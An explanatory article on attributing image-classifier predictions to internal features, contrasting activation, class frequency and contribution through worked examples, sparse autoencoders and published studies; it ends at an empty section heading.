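# Attributing a classifier's predictions to its internal features: activation, class frequency and contribution

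## Three questions about a classifier's internal features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "ambulance" or "van", from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures rather than from a programmer. To get from the picture to the label, a network computes hundreds or thousands of intermediate quantities. One may rise when the picture contains a wheel, another when it contains fur, and a third when it contains a patch of red next to white. Researchers call these quantities features, a term that covers anything inside the network that can be more or less active for a given input.

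A feature can be highly active in a photograph, and in nearly every photograph of the same class, without affecting the network's prediction, while a barely active feature can affect it a good deal. If a network labels a photograph "ambulance" and its wheel, stripe and street features are all highly active, those features may not have produced the label. The arithmetic behind this is short, and most of it happens in the network's last step.

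### From picture to predicted class

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the grid. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, with large values wherever the picture resembles the kernel's pattern. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an edge detector, whose grid has larger values where the picture contains an edge. A layer has many kernels and so produces many grids, called channels or feature maps. The next layer applies its own kernels to those grids. On the usual account, early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and later layers detect textures and then whole objects. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online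 textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes convolutional networks as still central to computer vision, alongside vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches.

Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every value, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Zero then means no match with the pattern, and a larger number means a stronger match.

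The word "unit" covers a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole channel. A unit's activation is its value for one input. A channel has a grid of values, which must first be reduced to one number. Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, studied CaffeNet, an image network whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid. They kept the largest value in each grid, giving 256 numbers per picture. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built networks that average each grid instead. The maximum reflects the strongest appearance of a pattern anywhere in the picture, while the average also depends on how much of the picture the pattern fills.

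The final layer turns this list of activations into one score per class, the class's logit. It does so with a weighted sum. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the logit of class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects unit $k$ to class $c$. With a positive weight, the unit's activation raises the class's logit. With a negative weight the activation lowers it, and with a weight of zero it makes no difference to that class. Each unit has a separate weight for every class, so the same activation can count for one class and against another. Many networks also add a constant for each class, the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it had little or no effect on performance.

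The softmax function converts logits, which can be negative and need not add up to 1, into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. In *Softmax Regression*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, a picture has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 21%, 69% and 10%. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is always the predicted class.

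Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The margin of one class over another is the first class's logit minus the second's. Chicken's margin over cat is 1.2, so chicken is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. A margin of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, a margin of 0 means the two classes are equally probable, and a negative margin means the second class is more probable. A feature that raises two logits equally therefore does not change the margin between those classes, however large its activation.

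### What a sparse autoencoder adds

One drawback of reading the units directly is that many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, relate it to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Under this idea, each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and the directions partly overlap.

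A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in order to separate those blends. Its encoder rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $z$, in which only a few entries are meant to be above zero for any one input. Its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

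Here the $W$s are tables of weights and the $b$s are constants. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the entries in $z$, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and corresponds to a fixed direction in the original activations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) expanded the 768 channels of an aircraft classifier's last stage into 8,192 latents. The decoder recovered 99.8% of the variation in the original activations from these latents.

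Latents can serve as features just as units can, and a researcher can change one and watch the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bird classifier in which one latent might indicate blue plumage. The researcher encodes the picture's activations and records the remainder that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The researcher then sets the blue latent to zero, decodes, adds the remainder back in, and runs the rest of the network. Because the remainder is added back, a change in the predicted species comes from the change to the latent and not from flaws in the autoencoder.

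Researchers have not settled whether the latents of vision models match anything a person would recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues compared standard measures of how interpretable these latents are. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a verbal description. A label such as "blue plumage" is therefore an interpretation of a latent, and it can be wrong even when the latent's effect is calculated correctly.

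### Active, typical, contributing

Take a picture, a prediction and one feature, whether a unit or a latent. There are three different things to find out about it.

1. Is the feature active for this input? This needs only the feature's activation and a threshold, which the analyst chooses.
2. Is the feature typical of the class? One picture is not enough here. The class frequency of a feature is the share of the class's examples for which it is active.
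3. Does the feature support this prediction? A feature's contribution is the part of a logit, or of a margin, that a stated calculation assigns to it for one input.

At the final layer, the natural way to calculate a feature's contribution is to multiply its activation by its weight. Deeper layers need other formulas. Researchers can check the result by ablation, which means setting the feature to zero or to its mean and measuring how the output changes.

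The final layer's weights are used to calculate every contribution, but not to determine whether a feature is active or how often it is active for a class. This is why the answers to the three questions can differ.

### An invented example: ambulance or van

The classifier below is a made-up example, much smaller than a real one. It has two classes, four features and no bias terms, and its input is one photograph. A feature counts as active if its activation is above 1. It counts as frequent for a class if it is active for at least half of that class's training pictures.

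| Feature | Activation | Frequency, ambulance | Frequency, van | Weight, ambulance | Weight, van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Red stripe | 2 | 80% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Street | 2 | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Roof rack | 0.5 | 5% | 60% | −1 | 1 |

The logit for ambulance is 3×1 + 2×1.5 + 2×0 + 0.5×(−1) = 5.5. The logit for van is 3×1 + 2×0.5 + 2×0 + 0.5×1 = 4.5. The classifier therefore predicts "ambulance" with a margin of 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 73% for ambulance and 27% for van.

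The wheels, stripe and street features are all active in this photograph and frequent for ambulances, but that doesn't show how much each one contributes to the ambulance logit's margin of 1 over the van logit. A feature's contribution to the margin is its contribution to the ambulance logit minus its contribution to the van logit. For each feature, the next table lists this difference and what happens when the analyst sets only that feature to zero.

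| Feature | Contribution to the margin | Ambulance logit without it | Van logit without it | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Ambulance |
| Red stripe | +2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Van |
| Street | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Ambulance |
| Roof rack | −1 | 6 | 4 | Ambulance |

Only the stripe holds the prediction up. Without it the van wins, 3.5 to 2.5.

The street feature has no effect on the classifier's predictions, since both of its weights are zero. Even comparing the two classes would not have revealed this. The feature is active for 70% of ambulances and only 40% of vans, so it is associated with ambulances and would look like evidence for them.

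Whether a feature supports a prediction depends on which alternative label the prediction is compared with. Wheels add 3 to the ambulance logit, as much as the stripe does, but they also add 3 to the van logit. Removing them therefore lowers both scores and leaves ambulance's margin over van at 1. If the labels also included "boat", with a weight of 0 for wheels, then wheels would contribute 3 to the margin of ambulance over boat.

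The roof rack is the opposite case. Its activation of 0.5 is below the threshold, and it is active for only 5% of ambulances, so it would never appear on a list of active and frequent features. Yet it lowers the margin by 1, half as much as the stripe raises it. This is possible because the final layer does not apply the analyst's threshold and multiplies 0.5 by its weights like any other number.

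In this example, each feature's contribution to the margin equals the drop in the margin when we set that feature to zero, because the final layer only adds the contributions together.

Kuwajima and colleagues found that the five CaffeNet feature maps most often active for ambulance pictures respond to white-and-red colouring, windows and tyres. For each prediction, their method lists features that are both active in the picture and frequent for the predicted class. They explicitly assume that such features contribute to the prediction. In the invented classifier, with a van as the alternative, this assumption holds for one feature out of three.

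We have to measure a real classifier to find out how far the answers diverge. Sharma's network names the correct aircraft family for 92.2% of test pictures, and the study examined eight of its latents closely. For three of them, the 50 image patches with the strongest activations all came from a single family: the Boeing 737, the Dash 8 and the Boeing 747. This measures the share of a latent's strongest activations that fall within a class, whereas class frequency is the share of the class's pictures in which the latent is active. Setting each of these three latents to zero across the whole picture lowered the margin by 0.11, 0.16 and 0.35 respectively. The average over all eight was 0.113, and no prediction changed. The effects were small but real, since zeroing a random latent moved the margin by only about 0.001.

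Blurring the image region where a latent was most active, together with its surroundings, had a much larger effect, cutting the margin by 4.9 on average and changing 22% of predictions. Blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5%. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many latents and places, so no single latent is decisive. Eight hand-picked latents in one classifier can't establish how common this is, and zeroing them one at a time may understate the effect of a concept that several latents share.

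### Why the distinction matters in an audit

An auditor usually wants to know which features a model uses to make its decisions. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a résumé screener may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. An auditor who finds that a gender feature is active for a rejected applicant, or frequently active among rejected applicants, has not yet shown that gender affected the scores. A list of active features that doesn't include gender doesn't rule out an effect either, because a feature just under the threshold can still change a close decision.

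Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, that the features of a network trained on medical scans can contain information that its final layer doesn't use. Gichoya and colleagues had earlier predicted patients' race from the features of a disease detection network by keeping the network fixed and training a new final layer on those features. The new layer learns its own weights, so its success shows that the features contain information about race, but not whether the original final layer uses it.

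The same gap matters for reliability. Hohman and colleagues found a feature for hands holding a fish in a network that accurately recognises tench, a freshwater fish. To judge whether the network would still recognise a tench in a pond, a developer needs to know how much that feature contributes to the prediction, which can't be determined from how often it accompanies the label.

Researchers have tested how well activation, class frequency and contribution agree by counting features over whole training sets, calculating contributions, and working out in theory what a correlation can imply. They have also removed features from trained networks, retrained networks to see which features are unnecessary, and studied whether people can use the resulting explanations.

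## Counting active features for an input and for a class

The method that linked ambulances to white-and-red colouring, windows and tyres works by counting active features. Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017) introduced it in *Network Analysis for Explanation*, and Kuwajima and colleagues published a longer version two years later. It requires no retraining and does not use the weights after the layer it studies, so it takes little compute to run on a network that somebody else trained. Its lists of features explain something only if certain assumptions hold, and counting is not enough to check them.

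### From 256 feature maps to three reasons

CaffeNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The method studies its last convolutional layer, conv5. The preparation runs once, on training pictures:

1. Reduce each of the 256 feature maps to its largest value.
2. Normalise this value by the map's mean over the training pictures.
3. Call the map active if the normalised value is above 2.
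4. For each class, count how many of 100 training pictures make each map active.
5. Store the five maps with the highest counts as the class's frequent features.

An explanation for a new picture then takes three more steps:

1. Find the picture's active maps in the same way, and let the network predict a label.
2. Look up the five frequent maps of the predicted class.
3. Keep the maps that are on both lists, and show at most three of them, those with the largest normalised activations.

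Activations are normalised because the maps have very different scales. The most common value of map 94 is 0, while that of map 22 is 38. Neither paper gives a formula, but the natural reading is that each activation is divided by its map's mean, so that "active" means more than twice the map's average. A map with a mean of 20 and a value of 50 is then active, and a map with a mean of 60 and a value of 90 is not. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so on this reading a map can be active in at most half of the pictures. It can still be frequent for hundreds of classes, and the procedure does not check whether a frequent feature of ambulances is just as frequent for vans.

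An annotator labelled each map by looking at pictures that activated it and describing what they had in common. Many maps received several descriptions joined by "or", so a reader can always pick the one that suits the picture. For example, one of the ambulance explanations in the 2017 paper cites "rubber tires or heads of birds" and "faces of black dogs or black square windows".

The 2019 paper explicitly assumes that different maps have different ranges and that maps and visual attributes have a many-to-many relationship. It also assumes that highly activated features contribute to the predicted label, and that features frequently active for the predicted class contribute strongly to it.

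The paper supports its assumption about activation by noting that ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. A stronger match with a pattern therefore gives at least as large an activation, but this does not establish whether CaffeNet's three later layers turn that activation into support for the predicted class.

The assumption about frequency came from looking at ambulance pictures. Kuwajima and colleagues marked the regions that activated the five frequent maps, recognised key parts of an ambulance, and inferred that the network relies on those parts. The marked regions only show what the maps respond to, though the inference is tempting because a person would use the same parts. The paper also has some causal evidence, since deleting frequent maps lowered accuracy faster than deleting random ones.

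### Confident pictures and predicted labels

ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class. For simplicity, the method uses only the 100 with the highest predicted probability for the correct class. It therefore measures how often a map is active among the class's easiest pictures, rather than across the whole class. Suppose a map is active in 650 of 1,300 ambulance pictures, including 95 of the selected 100. Its class frequency is 50%, but its measured frequency is 95%.

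This selection makes the count depend on the network's output. A map that raises the ambulance logit will tend to be active where the ambulance probability is high, and one that lowers it will tend to be inactive there. That may help the method find contributing features, but it equally favours any feature that tends to be active alongside them. It also means that when the network is unsure about a picture of an ambulance, which is the kind of case that most needs explaining, the method explains it using a list based on pictures unlike it.

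The class lists come from pictures that the network classified confidently. A new picture that resembles those pictures will probably share more active maps with them and receive a higher probability, whether or not the shared maps affect the prediction. This could explain why the network's confidence tended to be low when few maps were on both the picture's list and the class's list. Kuwajima and colleagues took that pattern as a sign that their account is close to the network's actual process.

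A more serious problem is that the method looks up the predicted class, since the true class of a new picture is unknown, so a wrong prediction receives reasons that suit it. In one example, CaffeNet classified a picture of a brambling, a small bird, on a tiled roof as a "thunder snake", and the explanation was that the picture has "squiggle". In another, a photograph of a flat-coated retriever was classified as a drake, and the explanation was that it has green, blue and colourful surfaces.

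Kuwajima and Tanaka present these as convincing explanations of mistakes, and they may be right about the snake, since the squiggle maps were active and the edges of the roof tiles look like snakes. But for this picture, the method can list only maps that snakes often activate. If the network had answered "brambling", the method would have taken its reasons from the brambling list, provided that at least one map on it was active. Because the answer determines which reasons the method can list, those reasons cannot be evidence of how the network reached that answer.

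In another example from the 2019 paper, CaffeNet misclassified a groenendael (a black sheepdog) as a flat-coated retriever, which is also black. The listed features were very similar to those for a correctly recognised groenendael. Kuwajima and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned enough attributes to separate the breeds. That is possible, but a list that fits both breeds can't explain why the retriever's logit was larger. The difference may have come from maps outside the top five or below the threshold.

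### Other ways to score a feature against a class

Class frequency counts how often a feature is active, regardless of how strongly. Researchers have defined several other statistics, which can rank the same features differently. In an invented example, a collection has 100 pictures each of ambulances, vans and boats, and three features count as active whenever their values are above zero.

| Feature | Active pictures: ambulance, van, boat | Activation when active |
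|---|---|---|
| Red stripe | 80, 30, 10 | 3 in ambulances, 1 elsewhere |
| Flashing light | 10, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Wheels | 100, 100, 0 | 3 |

**Mean activation.** *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks using a sparse autoencoder, averages a latent's activation over all pictures of a class, including those where it is zero. It ranks latents by this average, on the grounds that rarely active latents have low averages. This is true only if their activations are not too large. The flashing-light latent is active in only a tenth of the ambulance pictures, but its average is 2, close to the stripe latent's 2.4.

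**Class selectivity.** Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. With $\mu_{\max}$ for a unit's mean activation in the class where it is highest, and $\mu_{-\max}$ for its mean across the other classes, the index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The selectivity index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean activation in every class, to 1, for a unit active in only one class. The stripe unit's means are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The last two average 0.2, so its selectivity is (2.4 − 0.2) / (2.4 + 0.2), or 0.85. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low and that a unit that is never active (a dead unit) scores 0. The index works only if activations are never negative, because means of 1 and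 −0.9, for example, would give a selectivity of 19.

**Activation probability entropy.** Entropy measures how evenly something is spread, and it is 0 when everything falls in one place. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied it to the neurons of an audio network. They take the share $P_c$ of each class's clips in which a neuron is above zero, divide these shares by their sum, and compute

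$$H = -\sum_c \tilde{P}_c \log \tilde{P}_c, \qquad \tilde{P}_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}$$

For the stripe, shares of 80%, 30% and 10% become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08 when divided by their sum, and their entropy is 0.82, using natural logarithms. A neuron that responds to only one clip in the collection has an entropy of 0, so Kawamura and colleagues add two filters, which remove neurons with too little activity and neurons with a low rate in the class concerned.

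**Label entropy.** *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with texts. Its label entropy has the same form, but the shares come from summed activations instead of rates, so strong activations weigh more. The stripe's sums over all 300 invented pictures are 240, 30 and 10, which give a label entropy of 0.49. Lim and colleagues compute label entropy only from a latent's reference images, the ones that activate it most strongly. The 50 strongest stripe pictures are all ambulances, so the entropy over those 50 is 0 and leaves out the 40 vans and boats with a stripe.

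| Statistic | Red stripe | Flashing light | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequency, ambulance | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean activation, ambulance | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Class selectivity | 0.85 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Activation probability entropy | 0.82 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Label entropy, all pictures | 0.49 | 0 | 0.69 |

The wheels are the most typical ambulance feature when ranked by frequency and the least typical when ranked by selectivity. The two entropies also rank the stripe and the wheels in opposite orders of class specificity.

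**Patch counts.** CLIP's image network divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and PatchSAE computes each latent's activation for every patch. Lim and colleagues call a latent active in a patch if its activation $h$ exceeds a small threshold $\tau$. They count the active patches in each image $i$, and add up the counts over a class:

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[h_{i,j} > \tau], \qquad a_c = \sum_{i \in c} a_i$$

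Summing a latent's active patches over all pictures in a class mixes how many pictures it appears in with how much of each picture it covers. A latent that is active in 100 patches of a single picture has the same class total as one that is active in one patch of each of 100 pictures. Latents for sky or grass can therefore outrank a latent for a small part that every member of the class has.

**Correlation with class probability.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, correlate a unit's activation $x$ with the probability $p_k$ that the network gives to class $k$:

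$$\mathrm{corr}(x, p_k) = \frac{E[(x - \bar{x})(p_k - \bar{p}_k)]}{\sigma_x \, \sigma_{p_k}}$$

Here the bars denote means and the $\sigma$s standard deviations. If four pictures have activations of 4, 2, 2 and 0 and ambulance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.97. Unlike the other statistics, this one uses the network's output. But it measures only how the unit's activation and the output vary together, so even the street feature in the ambulance example, whose weights are zero, could have a high correlation.

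Kawamura and colleagues' results show that a class-specific feature can have little to do with classifying. Their main network learned by filling in masked parts of recordings, without class labels, and had no outputs for the classes they later tested. They found class-specific neurons for almost every class in eight datasets, from music genres to spoken languages, with about 100 per class on average. Some of these neurons also seem to respond to recording conditions. The neurons for "train" in one dataset overlapped more with those for "wind" in a second dataset than with those for "train" in that second dataset, probably because of wind noise in the train recordings. Kawamura and colleagues had to fit a classifier on top of the network and switch neurons off to find out whether such neurons matter for a classifier.

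### Active given the class, and the class given active

Class frequency is the probability that a feature is active, given the class. People often want to read it the other way round, as the probability of the class given that the feature is active. In classification terms the first is the feature's recall, or hit rate, and the second its precision. Bayes' theorem connects them. For a feature $A$ and a class $c$,

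$$P(c \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(A \mid c)\,P(c) + P(A \mid \text{not } c)\,P(\text{not } c)}$$

The base rate $P(c)$ has a large effect on how many of the pictures that activate a feature belong to the class. Suppose a feature is active in 90% of a class's pictures and in 1% of all others. If the class makes up half of the collection, 99% of the pictures that activate the feature belong to it. If the class is one of 1,000 equally large classes, only 8% do.

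*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how often one latent is active in pictures of 200 bird species. It is active in 29 of 30 pictures of Western Gulls, a class frequency of 97%, but also in 28 of 30 pictures of Heermann's Gulls and 23 of 30 of Mallards. The latent is active in 244 pictures of the ten species with the highest frequencies, so Western Gulls account for at most 12% of all the pictures in which it is active. Under a frequency method, it would be correct to list this latent as a reason for the answer "Western Gull", but the latent would not separate the species from its closest rivals.

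The threshold matters as much as the base rate. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined single units of AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is modelled. One unit in the layer after the convolutions looks like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 pictures that activate it most are monarchs. But the collection has 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that only those 60 pictures reach excludes the other 1,182. The paper's figures also allow the same calculation for a threshold of zero.

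| Threshold | Monarchs that are active | Active pictures that are monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 strongest pictures | 5% | 98% |
| Above zero | 94% | about 1% |

Both rows describe the same unit. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, though they grant that this depends partly on how the term is defined. The 1% understates how selective the unit is, because monarchs are only 0.17% of the pictures. The unit is above zero for about 17% of the other pictures, so a monarch is more than five times as likely to activate it. Its activation is therefore evidence of a monarch, but not enough to identify one. Since Gale and colleagues kept only correctly classified pictures, these figures may overstate how well the unit detects monarchs.

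Many studies report the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. This measures precision at a very strict threshold but gives almost no information about class frequency. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial dataset whose true features are known, avoids this by scoring each latent on precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, with a threshold of zero. The butterfly unit's F1 would be 0.09 at the strict threshold and 0.02 at zero. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds. The paper's stated reason is that negatives vastly outnumber positives when the task is to tell one class from all the rest.

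Some sparse autoencoders have no fixed threshold. The one that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained keeps the 64 or 256 strongest latents per picture, depending on the version of CLIP, and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on how strong the others are, so a gull latent with the same initial value can be active in a plain picture and inactive in a busy one.

### Unequal classes, true labels and predicted labels

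Class sizes affect some of these statistics but not others. With 100 ambulances and 100 vans, the red stripe is active in 80 ambulance pictures and 30 van pictures, so 73% of the active pictures are ambulances. With 900 vans, the stripe is active in 270 van pictures, and the figure falls to 23%. The class frequencies are still 80% and 30%, and the activation probability entropy also stays the same because it is computed from rates. PatchSAE's class totals and a label entropy computed from sums over a whole collection do change, because a class with nine times as many pictures adds nine times as much. Whether class sizes affect the selectivity index depends on how the average outside the class is computed. Gale and colleagues average over all pictures outside the class, which gives large classes more weight than averaging class by class would.

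Counts for the class "ambulance" also depend on whether it means pictures of ambulances or pictures that the network labels as ambulances. Lim and colleagues group pictures by their true class. Suppose the invented classifier is tested on 100 pictures of ambulances and 100 of vans, and the stripe feature is active for 80 of the ambulances and 30 of the vans. The classifier correctly labels 78 of the 80 ambulances with the active feature and 7 of the 20 without it. It also labels 10 of the 30 vans with the active feature as ambulances, but none of the other 70.

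| | By true label | By predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances with an active stripe | 80% | 93% |
| Vans with an active stripe | 30% | 21% |
| Striped pictures that are ambulances | 73% | 80% |

The association looks stronger when images are grouped by predicted label, as one would expect if the stripe, or something that comes with it, influences the predictions. Grouping by true label covers the images that show ambulances, while grouping by predicted label covers those the network classifies as ambulances. Kuwajima and colleagues' method counts features by true label but looks them up by predicted label, so the picture of the brambling, which the network classifies as a snake, is assigned the statistics of real snakes.

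### What an activation leaves out

Even if the active features are counted correctly, their activations can be misleading, because a feature may be active for reasons that are not apparent in the images that activate it most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, not to classify. Chatzoudis and colleagues argue that the latents that matter most for rebuilding need not be the ones that matter for the prediction. On a 100-class task, amplifying all of an image's active latents raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 61.1% to 64.5%. Amplifying latents selectively, with the help of the true labels of similar images, raised it to 82.0%. The argument is plausible, but this comparison supports it less than the gain suggests, because using the same labels without an autoencoder gave 81.9%. Nearly all of the extra gain may therefore come from the labels.

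An inactive latent is also poor evidence that its concept is absent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on a language model. For each latent, they had another model write ten new texts similar to those that activate it, then counted how many of the ten also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with a clear interpretation, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The failures were not due to poor texts, since human judges found 79% of a sample of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. One known cause is that a specific latent can displace a general one, so that a "math" latent stays at zero when an "algebra" latent is active. The class frequency of such a latent understates how often the concept occurs.

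A neuron can also be active because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. Write $C = 1$ if a concept is present in an input $x$ and $C = 0$ if it is not. A neuron $f$ encodes the concept's absence, in the context of that input, if adding the concept lowers its activation:

$$f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0])$$

A unit can depend on a concept that is absent from the pictures that activate it most. It only needs a negative weight on a feature that detects the concept, and some other source of positive input. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight of 1 on a feature for a setter's coat and −2 on a feature for a spaniel's snout. If the coat activation is 3, the unit outputs 3 when the snout activation is 0, 1 when it is 1, and 0 when it is 2. The pictures that activate the unit most show setters and no spaniel snouts, so an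 annotator would label it "setter coat", which leaves out one of its two inputs.

Hesse and colleagues first trained a very small network to tell pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. The output for "no green pixel" had learned this arrangement, with a positive weight from a red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from a green one. Then, in networks trained on ImageNet, they took the 100 pictures that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activates the channel least. In ResNet-50, a later design, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches lowered the activation much less than the chosen ones, so damage to the picture explains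 only a small part of the drop.

This establishes that suppression is common, but its function in networks is less certain. Hesse and colleagues describe channels that respond to one dog breed and are suppressed by parts of a similar one, such as a Border Collie and a Leonberger, though their evidence for this consists of selected examples.

A further experiment shows why absent features matter to an auditor. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on data in which every benign picture contained a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They applied the usual remedy, which is to discourage the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When they put patches on the malignant pictures instead, the network recognised only 17% of these, apparently because it still used a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Discouraging that as well raised the figure to 43%.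 Average accuracy with the patches swapped was then 59%, against 81% on pictures without patches, so some of the bias probably remained. A count of active features in the malignant training pictures would have missed the patch, because none of them contained one.

In a vision transformer, every patch can draw on information from the whole picture, so a latent may be active at one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP latent, named "Despair", whose activation in one picture was highest on a bare stretch of floor. The paper's method, CaFE, traces an activation back through the network and scores each input patch by its influence on that activation. It gave high scores to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent was active only when pills appeared together with a frowning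 face.

To test the method, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the original's patches one at a time. A latent's activation recovered faster when they added patches in the order of CaFE's scores than when they started with the patches where the latent was most active. They also sorted 100 latents in each layer by hand, a process they concede was subjective. Latents that activated in a different part of the image from the cause were rare in the early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22.

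A displaced activation does not change the count of pictures that activate a latent, because the latent is active in the picture either way. It does affect patch counts and, above all, the names annotators give latents. An annotator who looked only at the most active patch would have called the "Despair" latent a floor detector.

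## Calculating a feature's contribution to a prediction

A feature's contribution to a prediction includes the weights that connect the feature to each class, which a count of active features omits. For features that feed directly into the final layer, the calculation is exact and takes one multiplication per class. Deeper features affect a logit through more nonlinear steps, so several reasonable formulas can give different answers for the same feature.

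### Exact contributions at the final layer

A feature with activation $h_j$ and weight $w_{cj}$ contributes $w_{cj}h_j$ to $S_c$, the logit of class $c$. Together with the bias, these contributions add up to the logit with nothing left over. The feature's contribution to the margin of class $c$ over class $k$ is

$$(w_{cj} - w_{kj})\,h_j$$

A feature's contribution to a margin can differ from its contribution to the logit, as it did for the wheels in the ambulance example. A network with 1,000 classes has 999 margins per prediction, so an analyst who reports a contribution to a margin has to name the rival class. The class with the second-highest logit is a natural choice.

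Contributions to a single logit can also mislead, because raising all logits equally doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Suppose both weights of the street feature change from 0 to 5. Its activation is 2, so both logits rise by 10, to 15.5 and 14.5, and the probabilities stay at 73% and 27%. The street feature now contributes 10 to the ambulance logit, more than three times as much as the red stripe, but still contributes 0 to the margin.

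Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19 by adding the same term to every logit, which can't change the network's probabilities for any picture. The term was 10 times the sum of the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the regions of a picture that support a class. Heatmaps calculated from the logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, but those calculated from the probabilities did not move. Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the algebra holds for any picture. They also point out that training would not remove the added term, since the training loss depends only on the probabilities. A similar term could therefore arise by accident, though they give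 no example.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from the same algebra that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". For the question of why a network chose one class over another, this seems right. Margins avoid the problem because the added term cancels. Probabilities avoid it too, as their derivative shows:

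$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_j} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_j} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial h_j}\Big)$$

The bracket compares class $c$ with an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Its drawback is that it shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1. When a network is nearly certain, every feature seems to have almost no effect on the probability, even if some have large effects on the margin.

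### VisionLogic: which features reproduce the prediction

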